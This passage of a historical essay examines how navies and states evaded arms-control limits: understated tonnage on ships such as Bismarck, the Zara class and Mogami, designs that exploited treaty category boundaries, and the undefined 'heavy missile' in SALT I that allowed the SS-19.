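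Still, building the ships overweight by accident would not excuse the declaration, because the Japanese navy could work out what they weighed after the trials and kept calling them 10,000-ton cruisers. It then added another 680 tons in a refit between 1934 and 1936. The 3,000-ton allowance did not cover this because it applied only to capital ships and carriers.

Bismarck exceeded its declared weight by about 8,300 long tons, nearly the weight of a treaty cruiser. Growth during construction is a poor explanation for such a large excess. Designers have to settle a ship's approximate weight before drawing the hull, because the hull must displace water equal to that weight. A battleship with a hull drawn for 35,000 tons would have floated far too deep with 8,300 more, with some of its armour belt under water.

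Bismarck's legal position is less clear than that of the cruisers. Germany was not a party to the Washington Treaty. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935, it promised to limit its fleet to 35 percent of British tonnage, so understating a battleship's weight also left it more room for other ships. It accepted the second London treaty's 35,000-ton limit in a separate pact with Britain in July 1937, a year after work on Bismarck had begun, though Naval Gazing treats the 1935 agreement as already binding Germany to the treaty limits. In 1938 Britain and the United States used an escape clause to raise the battleship limit to 45,000 tons, which was more than Bismarck's real weight. Germany still kept to the false figure. In February 1939, Press Association's *First Big Battleship Launched by Hitler* quoted Hitler at the launch calling the ship the first of a squadron of "35,000-ton battleships".

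### What governments had to report

Under the 1922 treaty, a power replacing a capital ship or carrier had to send the others the new ship's standard displacement, length at the waterline, greatest beam at or below the waterline, and mean draught (the depth of the hull below the water) in the standard condition. It reported these figures when it laid the keel and again when it completed the ship.

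Until 1930, a signatory did not have to report the figures for cruisers it built for its own navy, but it did for cruisers it built for countries outside the treaty. Britain therefore had to tell Japan more about a cruiser it was building for such a country than about one for the Royal Navy.

None of the naval treaties provided for inspection. The California State College at Los Angeles Foundation's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study for the American arms control agency, found no sign that negotiators had considered a body to oversee compliance. The powers relied on good faith and on their naval attachés, officers posted to embassies abroad. The study found that these officers rarely complained of having too little information to judge compliance, except about a group of Japanese-controlled Pacific islands, where American officers suspected secret fortifications and could not visit.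 It reports that Japanese records did not support the suspicion.

The foundation's study traces British interest in the 1935 agreement to the Admiralty, which wanted solid information about German construction. The naval history blog Warshipsresearch (2025) reproduces one of the resulting notices, in which the German naval attaché in London reported the two ships later named Scharnhorst and Gneisenau as having a standard displacement of 26,000 tons, a waterline length of 226 metres, a beam of 30 metres and a draught of 7.5 metres. The notice included the dimensions partly so that Britain could check the displacement.

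### Estimating weight from dimensions

To estimate how much water a ship displaces, and so its weight, an analyst can imagine a rectangular box as long, wide and deep as the underwater part of the hull. The ship fills only part of the box because its ends and bottom are curved. Naval architects call this fraction the block coefficient:

weight = length × beam × draught × block coefficient × density of sea water

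If the dimensions are in metres and the density is 1.025 metric tons per cubic metre, the result is in metric tons. Large, fast warships of the period usually had a coefficient of about 0.5 to 0.6.

Bismarck had a waterline length of 241.55 metres, a beam of 36 metres and a standard draught of 9.33 metres. A box of that size holds about 83,160 metric tons of sea water. The formula gives a weight between about 41,600 and 49,900 metric tons, which includes the true figure of 43,978. The declared 35,000 long tons (35,560 metric tons) would need a coefficient of 0.43, which is implausibly low for a battleship, so anyone with the three correct dimensions could have seen that the declaration was false.

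Draught was the hardest dimension to check, because observers could measure a ship's length and beam from photographs or in harbour but could not see the bottom of the hull. The website on Bismarck gives the area of the hull at the waterline as 5,740 square metres, so each centimetre of draught corresponds to about 59 metric tons, and the excess of about 8,400 metric tons to roughly 1.4 metres. If Germany declared a draught of 7.9 metres along with the correct length and beam, a 35,000-ton ship would have a believable block coefficient of 0.51.

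The Scharnhorst notice passes the same test. Its dimensions and weight also imply a coefficient of 0.51, yet the ships actually displaced about 32,000 tons. Figures in a notice could therefore be consistent with each other and still be false.

British experts noticed that Bismarck's reported hull was wide and shallow. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, the navy's chief designer concluded that Germany meant the ship mainly for the Baltic, where it would face the Soviet Union. The false figures thus misled him about German strategy as well as the ship's size. By early 1937, some naval intelligence officers were arguing that the Germans had probably lied about the dimensions and that the ship was a larger one for raiding in the open ocean. They turned out to be right about the ship. The site says their view was politically inconvenient while the government was trying to appease Hitler,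 but it gives no evidence for this.

Naval Gazing estimates that a government could hide perhaps 30 percent of a ship's weight, beyond which the cheating became increasingly obvious. All the ships in the table were below that limit. At the Nuremberg trial, Admiral Raeder, the former head of the German navy, agreed that any expert who saw a 26,000-ton ship at sea would know it was not a 10,000-ton one.

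Smaller understatements of tonnage were harder for outside observers to detect, especially in cruisers. A reasonable guess at the block coefficient could easily be 10 percent too high or too low, an error that would cover most of the lightest Zara's excess tonnage. Standard displacement also excluded fuel, so an observer who read a ship's draught in harbour had to know how much fuel was on board. A Zara with empty tanks would have floated higher than a lawful 10,000-ton ship with the same hull and full tanks.

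### Gorizia at Gibraltar

An accident gave Britain a closer look at the Italian cruiser Gorizia, the heaviest of the Zara class. In August 1936, soon after the ship left Tangier on its way back to Italy, a forward tank of aviation fuel exploded. Gorizia reached Gibraltar on 25 August, and the British naval base there put it in dry dock for temporary repairs.

To set the supporting blocks correctly, a dock crew needs to know a ship's draught at both ends and the shape of its bottom. Once the dock is drained, anyone can measure the hull, and repairs to a damaged bow expose the thickness of the plates. Gibraltar's officials could therefore learn most of what the treaty reports were meant to disclose. They concluded that Gorizia was well above 10,000 tons. According to the naval history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, they also found that it had more armour than Italy had made public, and quietly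 told their superiors. The blog says that Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, never raised the matter with Rome. The repairs were finished by 9 September, and Britain made no formal complaint.

The timing suggests several reasons. The Washington Treaty was due to expire on 31 December, less than four months after the ship left the dock, and all four Zaras had been in service for years. Britain was also trying to bring Italy into the new London treaty, and an accusation of cheating might have ended that effort. Italy joined in December 1938 as part of a wider friendship agreement with Britain.

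Complaining about a violation would have gained little, because the treaty had no body to hear a complaint or order a remedy. Under the traditional rule described in the foundation's study, a violation released the other parties from their obligations once they detected it. Britain could perhaps have claimed the right to build larger cruisers, but it had spent ten years trying to make cruisers smaller.

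### What the extra weight bought

Italy's Zara class carried about three times as much armour as the Trento class before it, and no navy built a better protected cruiser until the American Des Moines class, begun in 1945. But much of this protection came from a lawful choice to fit smaller engines, of 95,000 horsepower compared with 150,000 in Trento. At the 45 pounds per horsepower used earlier for treaty cruisers, this saved about 1,100 tons. The Zaras were also about 1,000 to 1,400 tons heavier than Trento's design figure, so the additional tonnage provided only about half of the extra weight available for armour. France's Algérie, which stayed close to 10,000 tons, had a belt almost three-quarters as thick as the Zaras'.

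The armour did not save three of the four ships. At the Battle of Cape Matapan in March 1941, a torpedo from a British aircraft stopped Pola. Zara and Fiume went back to protect it, but British battleships surprised them at night and destroyed both at close range. The British sank Pola soon afterwards. Cruiser armour was not meant to stop battleship shells, and another thousand tons of it would have made little difference.

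The Myoko class gained less from its excess tonnage, since much of it was unplanned. Two of these ships, Nachi and Haguro, played a large part in the Japanese victory in the Java Sea in February 1942. They did most of their damage with torpedoes, which hit two Dutch cruisers within minutes of each other and sank both. The Washington Treaty had limited the size of a cruiser's guns but did not restrict its torpedoes.

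Bismarck's extra weight probably went mainly into protection and a larger hull. The ship carried eight 15-inch guns, like France's Richelieu, which was nominally 35,000 tons, and it was not much faster than the new British battleships. A British officer who watched it sink in May 1941 told the Daily Express (1941) that it "might be nearer 50,000 tons". That is close to its weight with full tanks, about 50,900 long tons. The newspaper remarked on how much gunfire and how many torpedoes the ship had survived, and suggested that a false tonnage might explain it.

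Britain had designed the King George V class, including Bismarck's opponent Prince of Wales, for 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. These ships also ended up overweight, but their designers had started from a limit that the Germans had ignored.

### Cheating and political withdrawal

The foundation's 1968 study concluded that the signatories had apparently honoured the naval treaties. It also concluded that the evidence did not support the Nuremberg charge that Germany had built capital ships above the agreed size. The tonnage figures for Bismarck, Scharnhorst and the Zara class contradict both conclusions.

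The same study found more violations under treaties with elaborate inspection than under those that relied on national honour. It explained this mainly by how the treaties came about, since the victors had imposed the Versailles terms on Germany while the naval powers had negotiated theirs. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that inspectors in Germany were looking for violations and found many. Nobody was inspecting Italian shipyards, so the count missed a cruiser more than 1,000 tons overweight.

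Harold and Margaret Sprout drew a stricter lesson from the period. They concluded that someone must police how states carry out arms control agreements, as Ernest May recalls in a foreword to the volume that contains *Arms Control and the Washington Conference*. The tonnage record supports the need for inspection, but it does not show that inspection would have saved the treaties.

The order of events suggests that Japan did not leave the Washington Treaty over another power's cheating. It gave notice in December 1934, twenty months before Gorizia entered the dock at Gibraltar. Japan objected to the ratio, which allowed it three tons of capital ships for every five American or British ones and which many Japanese had come to see as a mark of inferiority. According to the foundation's study, Japan's leaders also thought the limits might interfere with their plans for an empire, and they were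 probably right. Japan was understating the tonnage of its own cruisers, but being able to do so did not persuade it to stay.

Naval Gazing considers it unfair to call the treaties ineffective, despite the cheating. How much they achieved depends on what the powers would have built without them. The political scientist Bruce Berkowitz argued that the Washington Treaty may have been irrelevant, because voters would not have paid for a battleship race. John Maurer disputes this in *Arms Control and the Washington Conference*, noting that attempts at a naval agreement had failed in 1919 and that by 1921 the British government was resigned to building at least eight new capital ships. Most of those involved expected a treaty that would let the United States finish the large programme it had begun in 1916.

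If Maurer is right, the cheating was small compared with what the treaty prevented. The four Zaras and four Myokos together exceeded their limits by about 12,000 to 13,000 tons, slightly more than the weight of one treaty cruiser. Eight new battleships at the treaty maximum would have weighed 280,000 tons.

Japan withdrew from the treaty system, and after the treaties expired at the end of 1936 it had no limit on the size of its battleships and no duty to report them. Britain invited it to accept the new London limits, but Japan preferred to keep its building plans secret, even though joining would have entitled it to advance notice of other countries' ships. In November 1937 it began building Yamato, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

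## Ships built across category boundaries

Navies that understated tonnage got more powerful ships under a treaty limit, and they could also do so by designing ships to fall into a different class. When a treaty sets a ceiling, designers bring the measured value up to the maximum, but when it separates two classes, they have a reason to aim for the one it counts less strictly. They keep the property that decides the class on the favourable side of the line and make the rest of the ship as powerful as the rules for that class allow.

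A boundary can also make a tiny difference in weight very valuable. Under the 1922 treaty, an aircraft carrier of 10,001 tons counted in full against its country's total carrier tonnage, while one of 10,000 tons did not count at all.

### Ryujo, a carrier too small to count

In the official print held by the National Library of New Zealand, the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty defines an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons designed for the "specific and exclusive purpose" of carrying aircraft. The treaty limited Japan to 81,000 tons of carriers, according to the US Navy. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count toward that limit and came under the rules for cruisers and other warships, which did not cap a country's total tonnage.

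The negotiators may have thought that such small carriers hardly mattered. Japan's Hosho, the first purpose-built carrier that any navy commissioned, displaced 7,470 tons and could carry about fifteen aircraft. Japan launched it in November 1921, the month the conference opened.

Japan included a second small carrier, Ryujo, in its 1927 building programme. History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)* describes the original plan as an 8,000-ton ship with 24 aircraft, too small to count toward Japan's 81,000-ton carrier limit. If it had counted, it would have used about a tenth of that limit. To keep the weight down, the designers gave the ship a single hangar and almost no protection.

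After work began in November 1929, the navy decided that 24 aircraft were too few to be useful. The designers added a second hangar on top of the first without enlarging the hull. This made room for 48 aircraft, though the ship could operate only 37 at a time. The sides now rose almost 15 metres above the water instead of less than 5, and the narrow ship was top-heavy.

The second hangar also makes Japan's declared weight of 8,000 tons hard to believe. Navypedia, a reference site on warships, lists the real displacement as nearly 10,000 tons. After a top-heavy Japanese torpedo boat capsized in a storm in March 1934, the navy checked the stability of its other ships. It then added bulges and ballast to Ryujo and removed two of the ship's six twin gun mountings. A typhoon flooded the hangar in September 1935, and the navy had to raise the bow as well. By 1936 the ship weighed about 10,400 tons,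 enough to make it an aircraft carrier even under the 1922 definition.

By then the old definition no longer applied. In April 1930, five months after work on Ryujo began, the London treaty redefined a carrier as any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". The treaty, as reproduced on NavWeaps, also barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from having guns above 6.1 inches, though the 1922 rules had allowed 8-inch guns on such ships. Ryujo had the faults of a very small carrier and still counted toward Japan's carrier total. Japan completed no others of the type.

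The word "exclusive" left another way around the limit on total carrier tonnage, because a cruiser with a flight deck still counted as a cruiser. The 1930 treaty allowed such ships but limited them to a quarter of each country's cruiser tonnage. For the United States, that was 80,875 tons, enough for eight cruisers of 10,000 tons. The 1936 treaty instead defined carriers as ships "designed or adapted primarily" to carry aircraft, which also covered ships converted into carriers.

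### Mogami and the 6.1-inch boundary

The 1930 treaty allowed Japan twelve cruisers with guns above the 6.1-inch (155-millimetre) boundary, with a combined limit of 108,400 tons. Japan already had or was building twelve such ships, eight declared at 10,000 tons each and four at 7,100 tons each, which used the entire allowance.

Japan could not use its allowance for light cruisers, which had guns of 155 millimetres (6.1 inches) or less, to build more ships with 8-inch guns. In an exchange of notes in May 1930, Japan and the United States agreed that each could replace an old cruiser only with a new one from the same gun-size group. Japan's next cruisers therefore had to be light cruisers. Its light cruisers could total no more than 100,450 tons, but each could still weigh up to 10,000 tons.

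The Japanese navy chose guns of exactly 155 millimetres for its four Mogami-class cruisers and put fifteen of them on each ship, in five triple turrets. The weight of a shell rises roughly with the cube of its calibre, so an 8-inch shell is about 2.2 times as heavy:

(203 ÷ 155)³ ≈ 2.2

One salvo from Mogami's fifteen guns therefore weighed about two-thirds as much as a salvo from ten 8-inch guns. If Mogami's crews fired one and a half times as fast, which was plausible with the lighter shells, they could deliver the same weight of fire. The 8-inch shells would still penetrate thicker armour.

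Japan declared the ships at 8,500 tons each, although it had designed them to weigh 9,500, and the finished ships weighed about 11,000. The design weight was within the limit for a single ship, but understating it left Japan more of its total allowance for light cruisers. Four ships counted as 34,000 tons instead of about 44,000, and the difference was enough for another cruiser.

In 1935, British naval intelligence told the Royal Navy's chief designer the weight Japan had declared for its ships, and he remarked that the Japanese must be lying or building them out of cardboard. The real weight was about 29 percent higher, close to the most a government could plausibly hide.

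To save weight, the designers welded much of the structure instead of riveting it, made the superstructure of aluminium and installed ten boilers instead of the twelve in earlier cruisers. But they put too much weight high in the ship. Mogami was unstable, and firing its guns on trials cracked welds in the hull. The dockyards had to rebuild Mogami and its sister Mikuma soon after they entered service, and modified the other two ships before completing them. The added bulges made the ships more stable but about two knots slower.

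Mogami's 155-millimetre guns were the largest the treaty allowed, but Japan secretly broke the treaty by understating the ship's tonnage. The navy relied on both the legal gun choice and the false tonnage because the designers could not fit the guns, speed and armour it wanted into a ship of the declared weight.

### Brooklyn, a lawful answer to the same rule

Britain hoped that the 6.1-inch boundary would lead other navies to build cruisers of 6,000 to 8,000 tons, which it could afford to match. But the treaty did not lower the 10,000-ton limit for these ships, and the United States used all of it because it needed ships that could cross the Pacific. The General Board objected strongly to giving up 8-inch guns, but Admiral William Pratt overruled it.

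American designers developed the Brooklyn class from the New Orleans class of 8-inch cruisers and tried to match the older ships' speed and range. After Mogami appeared with fifteen guns, they gave Brooklyn fifteen as well. The United States built nine ships of this type, two of them to a slightly modified design.

| | Mogami as first built | Brooklyn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard displacement (long tons) | 8,500 declared, about 11,000 actual | 9,767 |
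| Main guns | Fifteen 155 mm | Fifteen 6-inch (152 mm) |
| Engine power (horsepower) | 152,000 | 100,000 |
| Speed (knots) | 37 | 32.5 |
| Belt armour | 3.9 inches, 5.5 at the magazines | 5 inches, 2 at the magazines |

The comparison also gives a rough check on Mogami's weight. Mogami's engines produced 52,000 horsepower more than Brooklyn's. At the 45 pounds per horsepower used earlier for treaty cruisers, the extra machinery would weigh about 1,040 tons. Adding this to Brooklyn's displacement gives about 10,800 tons, close to Mogami's real weight and far above the Japanese figure of 8,500. The two hulls differed in other ways, so the close match is partly luck. Still, a foreign designer who knew only the guns and speed had good reason to doubt the Japanese figure.

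Brooklyn complied with the treaty on both weight and guns, but it was the kind of large, expensive ship that Britain had wanted to discourage. The boundary limited the size of each gun, so navies fitted more of them.

### Deutschland, between cruiser and battleship

Germany's limits came instead from the Treaty of Versailles, which allowed it six old battleships and let it replace them after twenty years with ships of up to 10,000 tons. The Allies assumed that a ship of that size could only be a slow coastal defense ship.

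The treaty set no limit on gun calibre, but the Allied commission that supervised German naval disarmament could regulate the armament of new ships. The German navy wanted 7.5-inch guns for a class of light cruisers, and the commission made it accept 5.9-inch ones.

German designers considered using the 10,000 tons for either a heavily armoured 22-knot ship with four 15-inch guns or a 32-knot cruiser with eight 8.1-inch guns. After several years of studies, the navy settled in 1927 on a ship between the two, with six 11-inch guns and a speed of 26 knots. It rejected 12-inch guns partly to avoid provoking the Allies. Diesel engines saved weight and gave the ships a very long range. Welding cut the weight of the hull by about 15 percent.

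The result was the Deutschland class of three ships. Few ships were both fast enough to catch them and strong enough to beat them, since most battleships were slower and treaty cruisers had only 8-inch guns. NZHistory's *Admiral Graf Spee* explains that the British called them "pocket battleships" because they were cruisers by tonnage but had heavier guns than any cruiser.

Deutschland fell into a gap between two Washington Treaty classes, but its 11-inch guns made it a capital ship under the treaty's terms. A Washington power building a similar ship had to use capital-ship tonnage, and most of the powers had agreed not to begin any capital ships before 1937. France and Italy could still use replacement tonnage left over from 1927 and 1929. France responded to Deutschland by building the battleship Dunkerque, which was nominally 26,500 tons and more than twice the German ship's size.

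Germany offered to stop work on the first ship if the other powers admitted it to the Washington Treaty with 125,000 tons of capital ships, slightly less than a quarter of Britain's total. Britain and the United States were willing to make concessions, but France refused any change to the Versailles terms. The Allies had no legal basis for stopping Germany, because a 10,000-ton ship with 11-inch guns broke no rule.

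The real ships broke a rule because they weighed more than 10,000 tons. Deutschland had a standard displacement of 10,600 tons, Admiral Scheer 11,550 and Admiral Graf Spee 12,340. NZHistory's higher figure for Graf Spee, probably 14,000 tons, would fit a ship carrying some of its fuel, since it weighed about 16,000 tons fully loaded.

It was also unclear which measure of weight applied, because the powers had signed the Versailles treaty in 1919, before anyone had defined standard displacement. In Hansard's *HC Deb 07 March 1929 vol 226 c580W* (1929), a member of Parliament asked what a German ship of 10,000 tons standard would weigh by the method used in 1919. The Admiralty's spokesman replied that he could not estimate the difference, because Germany had not published how much fuel the ships would carry. If the older method included fuel, even a ship of exactly 10,000 tons standard was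 over the Versailles limit.

In December 1939 three British cruisers fought Graf Spee off Uruguay. The German ship did heavy damage but was itself damaged and took refuge in Montevideo, where its captain sank it after false reports of a larger British force outside. Two months later, the German navy reclassified its two sister ships as heavy cruisers.

### The gap of 1936

The negotiators of the second London treaty tried to deal with these intermediate ships by separating the classes. They barred the parties from beginning any new cruiser with guns above 6.1 inches until 1943, and limited new cruisers with smaller guns to 8,000 tons. These rules alone would have created a new loophole, because capital ships no longer counted against a national total. A navy could have built a 12,000-ton ship with 8-inch guns, too heavy to be a cruiser, and called it a capital ship. According to Naval Gazing,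 the treaty set a minimum size for capital ships to prevent this.

The text on NavWeaps divides capital ships into two sub-categories. Sub-category (b) contains ships of up to 8,000 tons with guns above 8 inches. Sub-category (a) contains all other ships that weigh more than 10,000 tons or have guns above 8 inches. Until 1943, no party could begin a ship of sub-category (a) below 17,500 tons, or any capital ship with main guns smaller than 10 inches. Leaving aside aircraft carriers and auxiliary vessels, the rules together allowed these new ships:

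| Calibre of main guns | Permitted standard displacement |
|---|---|
| Up to 6.1 inches | Up to 8,000 tons |
| Above 6.1 but below 10 inches | None |
| 10 inches or more | Up to 8,000 tons, or 17,500 to 35,000 tons |

The small ships with large guns were probably meant for coastal defence, like those of the Scandinavian navies. A navy could build nothing between 8,000 and 17,500 tons. That range included Deutschland, Mogami, Brooklyn and every 10,000-ton treaty cruiser, though ships already begun kept their status.

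A wide gap between categories is also harder to cheat across than a single tonnage limit. A navy could still declare a 10,000-ton cruiser at 8,000 tons. But to pass off a 17,500-ton capital ship as a cruiser, it would have had to hide more than half the ship's weight, and other navies would have noticed.

The rules had little time to affect the world's fleets. The treaty was due to take effect in January 1937, and the ban on intermediate ships was to last only six years. A cruiser could take most of that time to design and build, and Mogami took almost four years from keel-laying to completion. Japan never joined. Any party could also abandon the cruiser limits and return to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns if it judged that another power's cruisers threatened its security. It had to notify the others and give reasons, but it did not need their consent, and they then gained the same right. The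 treaty also let a country at war suspend its obligations altogether, and war began in September 1939.

Few ships were designed under the 1936 rules, so there is little evidence of how well the gap would have worked. Its logic was sound for tonnage, but the boundary between cruisers with smaller and larger guns was easier to cross.

### Rearming Mogami

A warship's turret turns on a ring above a fixed armoured tube called a barbette. If the ring suits two kinds of turret, a dockyard can swap one for the other without rebuilding much of the ship. Japanese designers planned Mogami's barbettes from the start so that twin 8-inch turrets could replace the triple 155-millimetre ones. From 1939, the navy made this change on all four ships, giving each ten 8-inch guns. It reused some of the old turrets on its Yamato-class battleships. With their new guns and torpedo bulges, the cruisers weighed more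 than 13,000 tons.

The 1930 treaty had allowed Japan twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns. Japan gained four more by converting the Mogamis, without building any new hulls. This broke no treaty, since the naval limits had expired at the end of 1936. Mogami had entered service in July 1935, so the limits applied for only the first seventeen months of its career, whereas the 1930 treaty assumed that a cruiser would last twenty years.

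Conversion potential is how easily a country can later change a compliant weapon into one the treaty limits. Mogami's was high because its treaty category depended on its guns, which were among the easiest features to change. They could be replaced in a refit, while a new cruiser took years to build. The Americans also adapted the Brooklyn design for 8-inch guns, but they built a new ship, Wichita, on a modified Brooklyn hull. Other governments had much more time to respond to a new ship than to a change of turrets.

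The negotiators understood this problem in the case of merchant ships. The 1936 treaty, like the 1922 treaty, restricted peacetime preparations for turning merchant ships into warships. The parties could strengthen a merchant ship's decks, but only for guns of about 6 inches or less. No similar clause stopped a navy from preparing a light cruiser for 8-inch guns. The 1936 treaty required four months' notice before a navy altered a ship in a way that moved it into another sub-category, but giving notice would not have made the alteration any harder.

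The 1930 treaty was stricter about old battleships that navies kept for training. To keep Hiei, for example, Japan had to remove the ship's main side armour, some of its guns and any boilers it did not need to reach 18 knots. These parts were much harder to replace than a cruiser's turrets. Even so, Japan turned Hiei back into a battleship after leaving the treaty system, as Naval Gazing notes.

A limit on the size of light cruisers' turret rings might have made Mogami's conversion slower and more expensive. Negotiators would have had to find a limit that allowed triple 6-inch turrets but not twin 8-inch ones, which might have been impossible, since Mogami's barbettes could take both. They would also have needed inspectors in the shipyards, because the turrets hid the rings once installed.

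## The SS-19 and the heavy missile that SALT I did not define

Japan could give Mogami bigger guns because the naval treaties limited a cruiser's guns but not the structure that held them. The SALT I negotiators of 1972 did roughly the reverse with missiles, limiting the size of the silo but relying on the undefined terms "light" and "heavy" to limit the missile inside it. The Soviet Union then replaced many of its SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, which fit the same silos after some rebuilding but weighed more than twice as much.

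### What the two sides agreed to

The *Interim Agreement* froze the number of ICBM launchers, so a country could strengthen its land-based force only by putting better missiles into the launchers it already had. Article II limited this by barring both sides from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for heavy ICBMs of a more recent type. The Americans were worried about the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile of the time. A summary of the agreement on an Aerospace Corporation website (2021) explains the article as a way to keep the Soviet Union from replacing older missiles with ones like the SS-9.

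Everyone at the talks regarded the SS-9 as heavy and the SS-11, of which the Soviet Union had about 1,000, as light. Article II gave no way to classify a missile between them in size. Article IV allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles within the limits of the other articles, so a new missile was lawful unless it was a heavy one in a light missile's launcher.

On 26 May 1972, the day of the signing, the heads of the American and Soviet delegations, Gerard Smith and Vladimir Semenov, initialled a set of agreed statements, which are interpretations that both parties accept. In one, the two sides promised not to "significantly" increase the dimensions of silo launchers when they modernised or replaced missiles. Smith said the same day that this meant an increase of no more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions". Semenov replied that this matched the Soviet understanding.

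Smith also made a unilateral statement, which did not bind the Soviet Union. He regretted that the Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. He said the United States would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then operational on either side, and that it expected the Soviet Union to take this into account.

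Article II and the agreed statement on silos bound the Soviet Union. The figure of 10 to 15 percent did too, for practical purposes, because Semenov had accepted it as the meaning of the agreed word. Smith's statement on missile volume did not bind the Soviet Union. He began it by acknowledging that the Soviet delegation refused to agree, and one government cannot bind another by announcing its own definition of a word.

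The Americans had good reason to accept that principle, since Semenov had also made a unilateral statement. He claimed that if America's NATO allies acquired more missile submarines than they had in service or under construction, the Soviet Union could add the same number to its own fleet. Smith replied that the United States did not accept this reasoning, and he rejected the claim again when Semenov repeated it on the day of the signing. The published statements include no equally formal Soviet reply on missile volume, so the Americans had a slightly better case than Semenov. But the Soviet delegation had already refused to accept a definition, and its later silence did not reverse that refusal.

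### How much 15 percent allows

The silo rule was looser than its percentage suggests. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume depends on the square of its diameter:

volume = π × (diameter ÷ 2)² × depth

If a builder makes the silo 15 percent wider and leaves the depth alone, the volume grows by 32 percent:

1.15² ≈ 1.32

If the builder also makes it 15 percent deeper, the volume grows by 52 percent:

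1.15³ ≈ 1.52

Widening a silo by 10 percent increases its volume by 21 percent, or by 33 percent if it is also made 10 percent deeper. A builder who kept the depth the same could widen the silo by only about 7 percent without increasing its volume by more than 15 percent.

Smith and Semenov did not settle which calculation they meant. "Dimensions" most naturally refers to width and depth, but they did not say whether a country could increase both by the full amount. They also gave a range, although a limit needs a single number. If one country widened its silos by 13 percent, the two countries could disagree about whether the change was permissible.

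Even a strict limit on silo size would have limited missile size only weakly, because designers could fit a larger missile into the same silo by using more of its empty space.

### How the missile dropped out of the text

Nixon arrived in Moscow for a summit with Brezhnev on 22 May 1972, while the two delegations were still negotiating in Helsinki. Three days earlier, Kissinger (1972), Nixon's national security adviser, had asked Smith to hurry. Moscow had complained that the American delegation was too slow, and it had listed the definition of heavy missiles among the open questions. Nixon wanted a final agreement by 24 May.

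Smith, in *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*, answered on 22 May that his delegation was still pressing for a definition but thought the Soviets were unlikely to accept one, though they might accept a statement on silo dimensions. He suggested that the two sides agree on silos and that the United States say what it wanted about heavy missiles in a statement of its own. Four days later, the two sides agreed on silos and the United States issued its own statement on heavy missiles.

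In between, the two leaders came close to a stricter rule. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the evening of 23 May records Nixon proposing a joint limit on silos and a unilateral American statement on missiles, with "significantly" defined as 15 percent. Without this, he said, a critic could claim in the Senate that modernisation would let the Soviet Union double the size of a missile, though Nixon did not know whether that was possible.

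Brezhnev disliked a unilateral statement because he thought it would look like one agreement in Moscow and another in Washington. He suggested that both sides promise not to increase the size of either silos or missiles significantly. Nixon said he preferred a joint agreement too, and Kissinger added that the limit should apply to the volume of the missile and the silo. They discussed figures of 5, 10 and 15 percent, and Brezhnev wanted to consult his colleagues before choosing one. He then summed up their understanding as no significant increase in the size of silos and missiles, with only the meaning of "significant" left to settle.

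Brezhnev also noticed a problem in the Helsinki wording, which allowed "replacement" as well as "modernization". To him, this seemed to let either side replace a missile with a different type of greater volume, and he would have preferred to allow only improvements to existing types. Nixon answered that a country could not increase the volume by replacing the missile. Kissinger pointed out that the two sides had long since agreed to the wording, which dated from January 1971, and Brezhnev dropped the objection. Nixon's answer was correct only if the agreement included the limit on missile size that they had just discussed.

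Nixon believed that they had dealt with missile size, so he offered to drop the question of mobile ICBMs as well. This was a small concession, because three days earlier the American delegation had withdrawn its demand for an explicit ban on them.

As the meeting was ending, Kissinger asked whether they could now instruct the delegations that neither the silo nor the missile could change in size. Brezhnev telephoned for about four minutes, then said he had reached only one person. He wanted to keep the text from Helsinki for the time being, "the one that deals with silos only", and promised a package the next morning. Kissinger agreed to send no instructions.

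On 24 May the Soviet side proposed that the size of silo launchers "will not be increased". The text still did not mention missiles, and it omitted the word "significantly". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversations* from 25 May records that Kissinger began by accepting this text. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, immediately offered to say that the silos would not be "substantially" increased, which he called a concession in America's favour. Kissinger did not want it, because a ban on any increase was stricter than a ban on a substantial one. He complained that the Soviets were withdrawing from a position his government had just approved.

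Gromyko said the Soviets were in general prepared to specify 10 to 15 percent. But Leonid Smirnov, the deputy premier who oversaw the Soviet arms industry, preferred the wording from Helsinki without a figure. The meeting then turned to submarines and made little progress.

They met again at half past eleven that night. Kissinger was now willing to return to "significantly" if the two sides agreed that it meant 10 to 15 percent. Smirnov thought this too specific for such a large document and asked what they would do about an increase of 15½ percent. He recalled that the Americans had proposed several versions in Helsinki, some in percentages and some in cubic metres. Kissinger replied that the United States had "not insisted on the volume limitation", though the two sides had discussed it. He called his offer on silos his last proposal, and the meeting ended after midnight without a Soviet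 answer. The Soviets accepted the following day.

Brezhnev therefore held back the limit on missile size on 23 May, and Kissinger gave it up two days later. Neither memorandum contains a Soviet refusal or a reason. The most likely reason is that the Soviet Union was already developing a missile that the limit would have banned. Smirnov must have known about it. Brezhnev may have made his offer without thinking of that missile, since he admitted later that evening that he had not yet discussed another proposal in his own circle.

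Kissinger was more concerned about submarines. Most of the talks on 25 May were about the missiles on old Soviet submarines, and he thought the Senate would reject an agreement that let the Soviet Union build new submarines without giving up old launchers. In his memoirs he denied that Brezhnev's deadline had made the Americans hasty, and wrote that they had used it to put pressure on the Soviets. That seems fair for submarines, where the Soviets made concessions, but the Americans had already conceded on missile size before the deadline arrived.

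Smith's delegation had meanwhile prepared for this result by sending the wording of the unilateral statement on heavy missiles from Helsinki on 23 May, the day Brezhnev told Nixon that he did not want one. Smith later confirmed to Kissinger that he would make the statement (Smith 1972, *Backchannel Message From the Chief of the Delegation*).

### A larger missile in an old silo

The table gives approximate figures for the SS-19 and for the light and heavy missiles on either side of it. The ranges cover different versions of the same missile.

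| | SS-11 | SS-19 | SS-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diameter (metres) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Length (metres) | 17 to 19 | 24 | 32 |
| Launch-weight (metric tons) | 42 to 50 | 105 | 184 |
| Throw-weight (metric tons) | about 1 | 4.35 | 4 to 6 |

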